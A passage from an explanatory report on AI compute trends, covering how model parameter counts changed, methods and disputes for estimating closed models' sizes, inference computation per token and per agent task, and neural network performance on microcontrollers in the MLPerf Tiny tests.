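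Switching from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law caused a one-time drop in model size and slowed later growth. If compute grows 5× a year, the optimal model size grows 3.2× a year under the Kaplan law and 2.2× under the Chinchilla law. Actual growth since GPT-3 has been slower than either, so the change of law cannot fully explain the slowdown.

Both laws minimize training compute without counting the compute used to run the model afterwards. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. Erdil argues that demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 far exceeded what developers had expected. They responded by training smaller models on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, which makes training less efficient but reduces the compute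 needed for each later use. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and that of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or more than 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, added to the effect. Erdil thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, were probably distilled from larger models. Reasoning at run time also favors smaller models, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees has to generate text far faster than a person reads. Developers have also begun to spend compute on generating training text with other models, which raises the compute behind a model without increasing its size.

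According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued when it introduced Kimi K3 that developers of open models had spent two years rapidly increasing reinforcement learning and run-time computation, while most of their models stayed near 1 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 31 times as many as GPT-3. It has only 28% as many active parameters as GPT-3 but trained on 110 times as much text, so the growth in compute came entirely from the additional text. No such figures are available for closed models, and Erdil's explanation of why they shrank rests on inference from prices and speeds.

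### How a mixture of experts separates stored from active parameters

Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and every token passes through all of them. A mixture of experts replaces each of these networks with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few.

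Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and all but one of them use experts. Each of those 92 layers contains 896 experts to choose from and 2 shared experts that process every token. A token passes through the layer as follows:

1. After the attention step, a small network called the router calculates a score for each of the 896 experts from the 7,168 numbers that represent the token.
2. The layer selects the 16 experts with the best scores.
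3. It compresses the token to 3,584 numbers and sends this shorter version to the selected experts. As Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains, data traffic would otherwise grow with every additional active expert. The shared experts receive the full version.
4. It adds the experts' outputs together, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer.

The model's published dimensions are enough to reconstruct both of its parameter counts. An expert of this type normally consists of three tables of weights, here with 3,584 × 3,072 entries each, or 33 million parameters in total. Across the model, the selectable experts then have

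stored: 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters

active: 33 million × 16 × 92 ≈ 49 billion parameters

The routed experts make up about 97% of the model's stored parameters but less than half of the 104 billion it uses for each token. Most of the other 55 billion are in the attention layers and the shared experts.

Adding experts while keeping the number selected at 16 increases the stored parameter count but leaves the arithmetic per token almost unchanged. In experiments for Kimi K2, Moonshot found that the error kept falling as it added experts at a fixed amount of compute, according to the blog post *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 used 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token, Kimi K2 used 8 of 384, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, so the ratio of available to selected experts has risen from 32 to 48 and then to 56. Kimi credits Kimi K3's design, including this sparser use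 of experts, with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2.

This approach requires a lot of memory. A server that handles many users at once must keep almost all the experts in memory, because the model routes different tokens to different experts. If it chose evenly among a layer's 896 experts, and independently for each token, 200 tokens would use about 97% of them.

Training is also harder. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how many tokens the expert received. The corrections affect only which experts the router selects. The original scores still determine the weight of each expert's output.

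Newer designs make parameter counts harder to compare. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory, of which only a few entries are read at a time. The model uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text but only 8 billion when processing a prompt, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the network. DeepSeek reports that the base model is about as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's with a third of the total parameters, but that figure excludes the lookup memory. With the memory included, the newer model has 748 billion parameters, 47% as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

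### Estimating size from speed and price

A model's speed and price give some indication of its size when the developer doesn't disclose it. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text, so on the same hardware a model with fewer active parameters can generate it faster. The smaller model also takes less hardware time per token, which allows a lower price.

In December 2024, Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o from its speed and price. OpenAI was serving it at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and charging $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using an Epoch AI model of serving costs, Erdil calculated the speeds and prices at which a company could offer GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia H200 chips rented for $3 an hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about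 an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. He thought the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The same reasoning gave an estimate of about 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic served it at around 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. With a very efficient setup, a company might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charged well above its costs, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably much smaller than GPT-4.

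To use this method, outsiders have to guess several things, including the chips, the number format, how many users share each chip and the profit margin. The result also mainly reflects active parameters. Erdil's comparison assumed that models were scaled-down copies of GPT-4 with the same ratio of active to stored parameters, but that ratio varies between designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 both use 49 billion parameters per token, so they should generate text at similar speeds on the same hardware, even though one stores 60% more parameters.

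### Estimating size from obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, proposed a method for estimating how many parameters a model stores from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a little-known museum opened. Earlier research found that language models store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows a larger number of obscure facts must have more parameters.

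*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) assembles 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Most of the easier questions came from a language model, while the harder ones ask about entries in Wikidata, a public database, or the work of little-known computer scientists. A question's level depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For instance, a question belongs to the third level if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not.

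Li then tested open-weight models, whose sizes are public, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Li's revised paper fits a line relating accuracy to the number of stored parameters in 93 models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and reads the size off the line.

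To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn, fitted the line to the others and predicted the omitted model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48. Predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. The fitted line gave about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model and about 18 billion for the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. A 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate.

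These errors are large because the line is shallow. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the estimated size by 16%, so five points double it. Anything other than size that affects the score therefore has a big effect on the estimate. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which would multiply its estimated size by 12 although its weights had not changed. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, the average gain was only 2.3 points.

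Among mixture-of-experts models, stored parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%. This would be expected if facts are spread across all the experts.

#### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attracted attention for its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and, after correcting two problems, got about 1.5 trillion.

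The more important problem was in the scoring. Li's original method subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a difficult level. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Without this change, models under 1 billion parameters averaged about −0.39 instead of 0.05, while those above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

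Raising the small models' scores flattened the line, which increased the size estimates beyond its end. A closed model that scored 10 points above the largest open models would appear to be about 4.8 times their size with the adjustment, compared with about 2.3 times without it. The adjusted line also fitted less well, explaining 82% of the variation instead of 92%, and the factor for the 90% interval rose from 3.0 to 5.7.

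The other problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions, most of them difficult, were ambiguous or wrong, according to Benjamin and Lawrence. In 86 cases, at least two established researchers shared the name in the question. Another question was which country Cape Simpson is in. The only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

Benjamin and Lawrence did not regard 1.5 trillion parameters as a reliable estimate of GPT-5.5's size. They took the gap between the two results as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices. They confirmed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of size and that stored parameters predict accuracy better than active ones. They considered this advantage smaller than it looked, since the typical prediction error was only about 13% higher with active parameters. They also confirmed Li's finding that factual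 recall at a given size has not improved over time.

In the revised paper, Li acknowledged the critique and scored wrong answers as zero, the same as refusals, so that scores cannot become negative. Li also removed 89 flawed questions, which changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

| Version | Wrong answer | Negative scores on a level | Questions | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
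| Li, original | −1 | Raised to zero | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | Kept | 1,269 | About 1.5 trillion |
| Li, revised | 0 | Cannot occur | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1 trillion) |

The new estimate is half the original one, and its interval only just includes the replication's result. The open models don't provide enough evidence to determine which scoring is best. Li tried penalties from 0 to 2 points for a wrong answer and found that the quality of the fit barely changed, while the estimates shifted by a factor of two to three, depending on the developer. Among models with known parameter counts, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the trillion-parameter Kimi models are large enough to help fit the top of the line. Kimi K3 would extend the known range to 2.8 trillion parameters.

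Refusals can also make the estimates too low. The revised estimates for four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, without reasoning, are 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2 trillion parameters. Li does not believe the models shrank. The later versions more often decline to answer when unsure, and the method counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge, so Li treats these estimates as lower bounds.

Two comparisons with other evidence mildly support the method. The revised estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion parameters, against the 3 trillion that Musk's remarks imply. GPT-4o's reported score corresponds to about 390 billion, roughly twice Erdil's figure. But GPT-4's score corresponds to about 620 billion, a third of the usual figure of 1.8 trillion, which is near the edge of the 90% interval. The method can distinguish a model of 100 billion parameters from one of several trillion,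 but it can't show whether GPT-5.5 is larger than Kimi K3.

### Erdil's forecasts two years on

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that models would stop shrinking. The move to the Chinchilla law could happen only once, he didn't expect demand to jump so sharply again, and he thought better hardware would make larger models affordable. He gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

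The evidence for closed models leans in his favor. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, Li's estimates put GPT-5 (2.0 trillion), Grok 3 (2.1 trillion) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.0 trillion) above it. Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4, is below it at 0.85 trillion, but refusals may have lowered its score. All four 90% intervals include 1.8 trillion, so none of these estimates is decisive alone. It may be fairer to compare the models with GPT-4's own result on the same test, 620 billion, which all four exceed. However, the replication's estimate for GPT-5.5, a later model than any of these, is below 1.8 trillion. Musk's figure for Grok is the only direct statement from a developer, and it supports the forecast. Open models of the time, including Kimi K2, were smaller than GPT-4.

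Erdil also gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation first appeared. He calculated that a company could already serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters, but only at around $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. Using it would cost nearly as much as hiring a person. He expected most customers to do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

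That forecast runs until about 2028. If the 2025 generation had 2 to 3 trillion parameters, tenfold growth would bring models to 20 to 30 trillion. The largest model publicly known to be in training is xAI's, with 10 trillion parameters, and Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 2.4 times the one for GPT-5. Growth so far is consistent with the forecast, which has more than a year left.

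## Computation each time a model is used

The computation that a model performs in a day is the product of three quantities:

operations per day = operations per forward pass × passes per answer × answers per day

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An image classifier makes one pass per picture. A language model makes one pass for each token it writes and also processes the prompt, so its computation is better measured per token than per pass. Operations per token have not risen steadily since 2020 among the largest language models of known size, but tokens per answer and answers per day have both grown quickly.

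### Operations per image

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) compares the number of operations image classifiers need per picture with their scores on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. It covers published networks chosen for their popularity and accuracy.

| Network | Year | Accuracy | Operations per picture |
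|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 1.42 billion |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 69.8% | 3.00 billion |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 70.6% | 1.14 billion |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 79.1% | 1.40 billion |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 81.5% | 1.40 billion |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2021 | 90.2% | 1,040 billion |

Running the most accurate networks came to require far more computation. EfficientNet-L2 needs about 730 times as many operations as AlexNet, or growth of 2.1× a year over nine years, though that rate comes from only two models. The computation needed to reach a given accuracy fell over the same period. MobileNet, released three years after GoogLeNet, was slightly more accurate with 38% of the operations, and by 2019 a network using as many operations as AlexNet made fewer than half as many errors. The final step in the table, from 81.5% to 90.2% accuracy, multiplied the number of operations by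 more than 700.

EfficientNet-B1 and NoisyStudent-B1 require the same amount of computation each time they are used. NoisyStudent-B1 is 2.4 percentage points more accurate because its developers trained it on extra images, which adds computation only during training.

Parameter counts predict computation less well for image networks than for language models. Doubling the height and width of an image roughly quadruples the operations in a network that slides its parameters across the image, but adds no parameters. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between parameters and operations in networks of this kind, compared with 0.99 in transformers, the design behind most language models.

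To estimate energy, they divided each network's operations by the number of operations per joule that Nvidia chips achieved in the year the network was released. More efficient chips slowed the growth in energy per picture, but it remained exponential for the most accurate networks. The trend across all the networks was almost flat. The best image classifiers were approaching 100 joules per picture, about what a human body uses in a second. These are estimates from chip specifications, and operations predict energy less well when the designs differ.

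Desislavov and colleagues concluded that models in general use, which tend to arrive a year or two after a breakthrough, could keep improving with almost constant energy use. This assumes that the number of passes stays constant, but they expected it to rise as AI became more widely used.

Later work found a similar pattern in language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10× a year, of which better algorithms account for about 3×. But running the best available model on the same benchmarks became more expensive. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are only a rough measure of computation.

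### Operations per token

At two operations per active parameter, GPT-3 needs 350 billion operations per token. Kimi K3 stores 16 times as many parameters but needs 208 billion operations per token, 41% fewer. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, from *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026).

| Model | Release | Stored parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 350 billion |
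| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 810 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 64 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 74 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 44 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 208 billion |

The drop after Llama 3.1 came from the move to mixtures of experts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small-scale example of the same effect, a Korean model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, and the same 33 billion active parameters. Developers can still choose to use more compute per token. Kimi K3, for example, needs more than three times as many operations per token as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The figures for closed models are unknown.

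These counts leave out attention, for which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a formula:

attention operations per token ≈ 2 × (k + v) × heads × layers × context

Context is the number of earlier tokens the model uses. Each layer runs several comparisons in parallel, called heads. For each head, k is the number of values used to compare tokens, and v is the number used to retrieve information from them. A model with 61 layers and 64 heads per layer, as in A.X K2, needs about 2 million attention operations for each earlier token if k and v are both 128. With 8,000 tokens of context, that adds 16 billion operations to the 66 billion for the weights. With 128,000 tokens, it adds 256 billion, about four times as many as the weights require.

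Kimi K3's design reduces this growth. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), only 24 of its 93 layers look back over the whole text, while the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary.

### Tokens per answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the version before it, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*. An increase of that size outweighs several years of change in operations per token.

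Newer models can also reach the same result with less reasoning. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) describes an Epoch AI analysis in which OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025 and solved about 27% of them. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the computation may have fallen by a larger or smaller factor than the number of tokens.

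Agents, which are language models that work on a task in many rounds, calling tools such as a file editor or a test program and reading the results, use far more computation. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a problem took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. These ratios show how much token use rises when a user moves from asking questions to delegating tasks, and are not growth rates, because they compare different kinds of work.

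Most of the tokens are input that the model has already seen. At every round the agent sends the whole history again, so if each of R rounds adds k tokens, the total input is

k × R × (R + 1) ÷ 2

If a task takes 100 rounds and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Servers avoid most of the repeated computation by keeping the model's cache from one round to the next.

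Token use is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that it typically varied about twofold across four runs on the same problem, and 30-fold in extreme cases. The runs that used more tokens were little or no more successful, and they involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Human ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted token use.

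Everyday use looks similar. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded more than 8,000 sessions of agent use at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, totaling 3.4 million requests (roughly 400 per session) and 610 billion tokens. In the subset they published, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and a cache could supply more than 95% of the input. The staff are heavy users, and input length depends on the software that runs the agent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a set of coding tasks with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens, though it cuts off the longest ones.

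#### A short reply and an agent's task

The following example uses Kimi K3's 208 billion operations per token. The first case is a short reply, with 500 tokens of input and 300 of output. The second adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The third is an agent's task of 100 requests, each of the median size that Quilici and colleagues found. With 95% of the input cached, the model processes 7,100 new input tokens and generates 444 output tokens per request.

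| | Tokens handled | Tokens computed | Operations | Relative to the short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 800 | 800 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Reply with reasoning | 5,800 | 5,800 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| Agent's task | 14.2 million | 754,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 940 |
| Agent's task without a cache | 14.2 million | 14.2 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 18,000 |

The cache reduces the agent's computation by a factor of 19, so agents' token totals greatly overstate their computation. The example leaves out attention, which would raise the agent's figures by more than the reply's because the agent's context is much longer. The cache also has to be stored and read. Epoch AI's formula for Kimi K2.6, a close relative of Kimi K2, gives about 5 GB per user for 142,000 tokens of context.

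A data center can generate fewer tokens per second when inputs are longer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips in service at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips could generate 500 million per second, a fortieth as many.

### Answers per day

Google publishes the longest series of figures on total use. Its services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). The total grew 49-fold in the first year and about 7-fold in the second.

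Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that Google's models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute for outside developers. A year later, the rate was nearly 32 billion a minute, about 4.6 times as high, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, went from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion.

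Token totals depend on both the number of answers and their length. Google has reported growth in requests to its Gemini app, but not the number of tokens per request. In the year to May 2026, the app's monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million and its daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so each user made about three times as many requests. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cautions that such totals measure computing effort more than use. The totals also combine tokens from models of very different sizes, so nobody outside Google can convert them into operations.

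Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly 10× a year, though it calls this figure highly uncertain. It estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate from a fixed model is growing 3.4× a year. Capacity for agents has grown somewhat faster, with a 4.6-fold rise in one year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A gap this large between demand and capacity would push up prices or move users to smaller models, which need fewer operations per token.

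### A device with fixed power and a deadline

A data center can meet growing demand by adding chips. A robot or a phone has the chips it was built with, a power limit that its battery and cooling impose, and often a time by which it must respond. For a language model on such a device,

answer time = input tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed

energy per answer = power × answer time

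Cai and colleagues tested a 2024 phone that, running a 3-billion-parameter model, processed up to 656 prompt tokens per second and generated up to 27. Suppose a robot with the same speeds must answer a 300-token prompt within two seconds. Processing the prompt takes 0.46 seconds, which leaves time to generate about 42 tokens, or roughly 30 words. At 5 watts, the whole response uses 10 joules. Generating 1,000 reasoning tokens first would add 37 seconds and 185 joules.

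Faster hardware would offset only part of the growth in tokens. Doubling the writing speed would raise the limit from 42 tokens to 83, but an upgrade to a model that writes 17 times as much, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, would need about 700. Agents are even less practical. At 656 tokens per second, the device would need 41 seconds to read the mean input in Artificial Analysis' coding tasks and more than three and a half minutes to read the median input at SemiAnalysis. Real times would be longer because attention slows the reading of long texts. A cache avoids reading the same text twice, but it takes up memory that the device also needs for weights.

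Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model listed in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026), uses 3 billion parameters per token, the same number as the model on the phone. However, its 30 billion stored parameters take 15 GB at 4 bits each, which is more than the working memory of many phones.

Image networks are easier to plan for, because every picture takes the same amount of computation. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the network has 33 milliseconds to process each one. EfficientNet-B1 would then need 42 billion operations per second, about 0.3% of the 16 trillion that Cai and colleagues measured on the phone's NPU. EfficientNet-L2 would need 31 trillion, about twice that measured rate. A developer can calculate this load before choosing a chip and multiply it by the number of cameras.

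The computation a language model uses depends on the length of its output, and the amount an agent uses can double from one run to the next. A product that must answer within a set time therefore needs a hard limit on tokens per answer, and its developer has to test how well the model performs when it reaches that limit.

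## Networks on microcontrollers and sensors

A microcontroller combines a processor and its memory on one cheap, low-power chip. Products such as earbuds, thermostats and vibration sensors run neural networks on these chips to recognize a spoken command or a failing motor. The standard test networks for these chips have not grown since 2021, while better chips and software have made them several times faster. Newer microcontrollers with a small neural processing unit (NPU) can run networks about ten times as large.

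### Two memory limits

A network on a microcontroller has to fit into two memories. One of them, flash memory, keeps its contents when the power is off and holds the weights and the program. The program can take more space than the weights. Plumerai (2022), a company that sells software for running networks on microcontrollers, tested a keyword-spotting network with about 60 KB of weights. The network needed 126 KB of code with TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers (TFLM), the most common free software for this purpose, and 46 KB with Plumerai's own product.

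Working memory holds the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The peak usually comes early in the network, at a layer whose input and output must both be in memory at the same time. In an image network with 8-bit numbers, each of them takes

bytes = height × width × channels

where the channels are the values that the network calculates for each position in the picture.

For example, MLCommons' person-detection network takes an image of 96 × 96 pixels. One of its first layers turns a 48 × 48 grid with 8 channels (18 KB) into a grid of the same size with 16 channels (36 KB), so the input and output together take 54 KB. TFLM needs 98.8 KB for this network, while Plumerai's software needs 36.5 KB. Because 36.5 KB is barely more than the output alone, Plumerai's software must reuse the input's space or process the layer in pieces.

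These limits rule out many networks that run easily on a phone. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) compares MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones, with the STM32F746, a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics (ST). The table also gives the paper's figures for MCUNet, a family of networks that a search program designs to fit a given amount of memory.

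| | STM32F746 has | MobileNetV2, 8-bit | MCUNet with TinyEngine | MCUNet with TFLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 320 KB | 1,700 KB | 260 KB | 493 KB |
| Flash | About 1,000 KB | 3,400 KB | 835 KB | 1,091 KB |

MobileNetV2 needs 5.3 times the chip's working memory and more than three times its flash. It would still exceed both if its numbers were stored in 4 bits instead of 8. MCUNet fits, but only with TinyEngine, software that generates code for one network instead of interpreting a general description of it. This version of MCUNet classifies 61.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 71–73% for MobileNetV2 on larger chips.

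TinyEngine was also much faster than TFLM, taking 336 milliseconds per picture on another ST chip, compared with 7.8 seconds for TFLM. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in their arithmetic routines. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, found that Arm's optimized routines alone cut the time for a small speech network from 488 to 46 milliseconds. When TFLM used those routines, Plumerai's software was only 1.7 times as fast.

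A smaller input image saves working memory without changing the weights. When the input to one network in the survey by Le and colleagues was reduced from 176 × 176 pixels to 64 × 64, the network's working memory fell from 259 to 35 KB and its time per image from 176 to 23 milliseconds. It still needed about 780 KB of flash, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 37%.

A network can exceed a microcontroller's flash or its working memory. MLCommons' anomaly-detection network has about 277 KB of weights but needs only 2.6 KB of working memory with TFLM. Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025), in *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, list an image network that needs 200 KB of flash and 1,006 KB of working memory. An extra flash chip can hold weights that don't fit, but external working memory is a poor substitute for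 on-chip memory because each access takes much more time and energy.

### The MLPerf Tiny tests

MLCommons published the first results of its MLPerf Tiny tests in June 2021, with four tasks, and added a fifth in September 2025. In the main division, every entrant must run a mathematically equivalent version of the same network, so the work stays nearly constant from round to round. Entrants may convert the network to 8-bit numbers and choose their own software and chip. The sizes and operation counts below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the quality targets come from MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*.

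| Test | Input | Network size | Multiply-adds per input | Required quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | A short recording of one word | 60 KB | 2.7 million | 90% correct |
| Person detection | A 96 × 96 picture | 301 KB | 7.2 million | 80% correct |
| Image classification | A 32 × 32 picture, ten categories | 99 KB | 12.5 million | 85% correct |
| Anomaly detection | The sound of a toy car | 277 KB | 0.26 million | AUC of 0.85 |
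| Streaming wake word | 20 minutes of continuous sound | – | – | At most 8 false alarms and 8 misses |

An AUC of 0.85 means that the network gives a recording of a faulty machine a higher anomaly score than a recording of a healthy one 85% of the time. Only two of the original four networks are under 100 KB, although MLCommons describes the networks as typically below that size.

The original tests give the chip one prepared input at a time. They leave out much of what an always-on sensor does, such as converting raw sound into a form the network can use and sleeping between inputs. The streaming test covers these steps. According to MLCommons, the chip processes a recording with music, speech and traffic noise in which the word "Marvin" occurs 50 times, and a detection counts only if it comes within a second of the word's end. The test also records the duty cycle, the share of time the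 processor is busy. Syntiant (2025), a maker of low-power AI chips, reported a duty cycle of about 2% for its NDP120.

### Speed and energy since 2021

The table shows times per input in milliseconds. The 2021 figures come from Cox, Oliver and Lewis's *MLPerf Tiny Inference Benchmark Lays Foundation for TinyML Technology Evaluation, Commercialization* (2021), the 2022 figures from Plumerai, and the 2025 figure from STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025).

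| Round | Chip and software | Person detection | Image classification | Keyword spotting | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | STM32L4R5, reference software | 603 | 704 | 182 | 10.4 |
| November 2022 | STM32L4R5, ST | 231 | 227 | 75 | 7.6 |
| November 2022 | STM32L4R5, Plumerai | 209 | 173 | 72 | 5.6 |
| September 2025 | STM32U3, ST | – | – | About 21 | – |

The first three rows use the same type of chip, so the differences between them come from software. The best times improved by a factor of 1.9 to 4.1 in 17 months. Much of this looks like a one-time gain. STMicroelectronics' *AI:STM32Cube.AI model performances* lists a time of 179 milliseconds for image classification on this chip with a later version of ST's software, still slightly slower than Plumerai's software in 2022.

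Keyword spotting became 8.7 times as fast over the four and a quarter years between the first and last rows. That is about 1.7× a year, though the rate comes from only two systems. Better software on the old chip made it 2.5 times as fast, and the rest of the speedup came later, mostly with the newer chip.

Energy per input matters more than speed for many battery-powered sensors. The figures in the last column below are based on one keyword inference per second and a 2,400-joule coin cell, and exclude microphone and standby power.

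| Chip | Source of the measurement | Time | Energy per inference | Coin cell lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32L4R5 | ST, outside the official tests | 71 ms | 2,937 microjoules | 9 days |
| STM32U5 | ST, outside the official tests | 45 ms | 1,107 microjoules | 25 days |
| STM32U3 | ST, September 2025 round | About 21 ms | About 500 microjoules | About 8 weeks |
| Syntiant NDP120 | April 2022 round | 1.8 ms | 49.6 microjoules | 18 months |
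| Syntiant Core 2 design, as in the NDP120 | April 2024 round | 1.5 ms | 43.8 microjoules | 21 months |

The figure for the STM32U3 is based on a corrected power of 24.5 milliwatts. A post by STMicroelectronics gives 245 milliwatts, which would make the chip less efficient than the STM32L4. But the same post puts its energy use at nearly a sixth of the STM32L4's, which fits 24.5 milliwatts.

Syntiant's specialized design used far less energy than ST's general-purpose chips from the start, but it improved slowly. In two years, its time per inference fell by 17% and its energy by 12%. Syntiant's 2022 figures come from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, and its later figures come from Syntiant (2024).

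The sample is small, and companies choose which results to submit. MLCommons (2025) counted 70 results from four participants in the September 2025 round, down from 91 from seven participants in April 2024. Only 27 of the 70 included power measurements.

### What small NPUs changed

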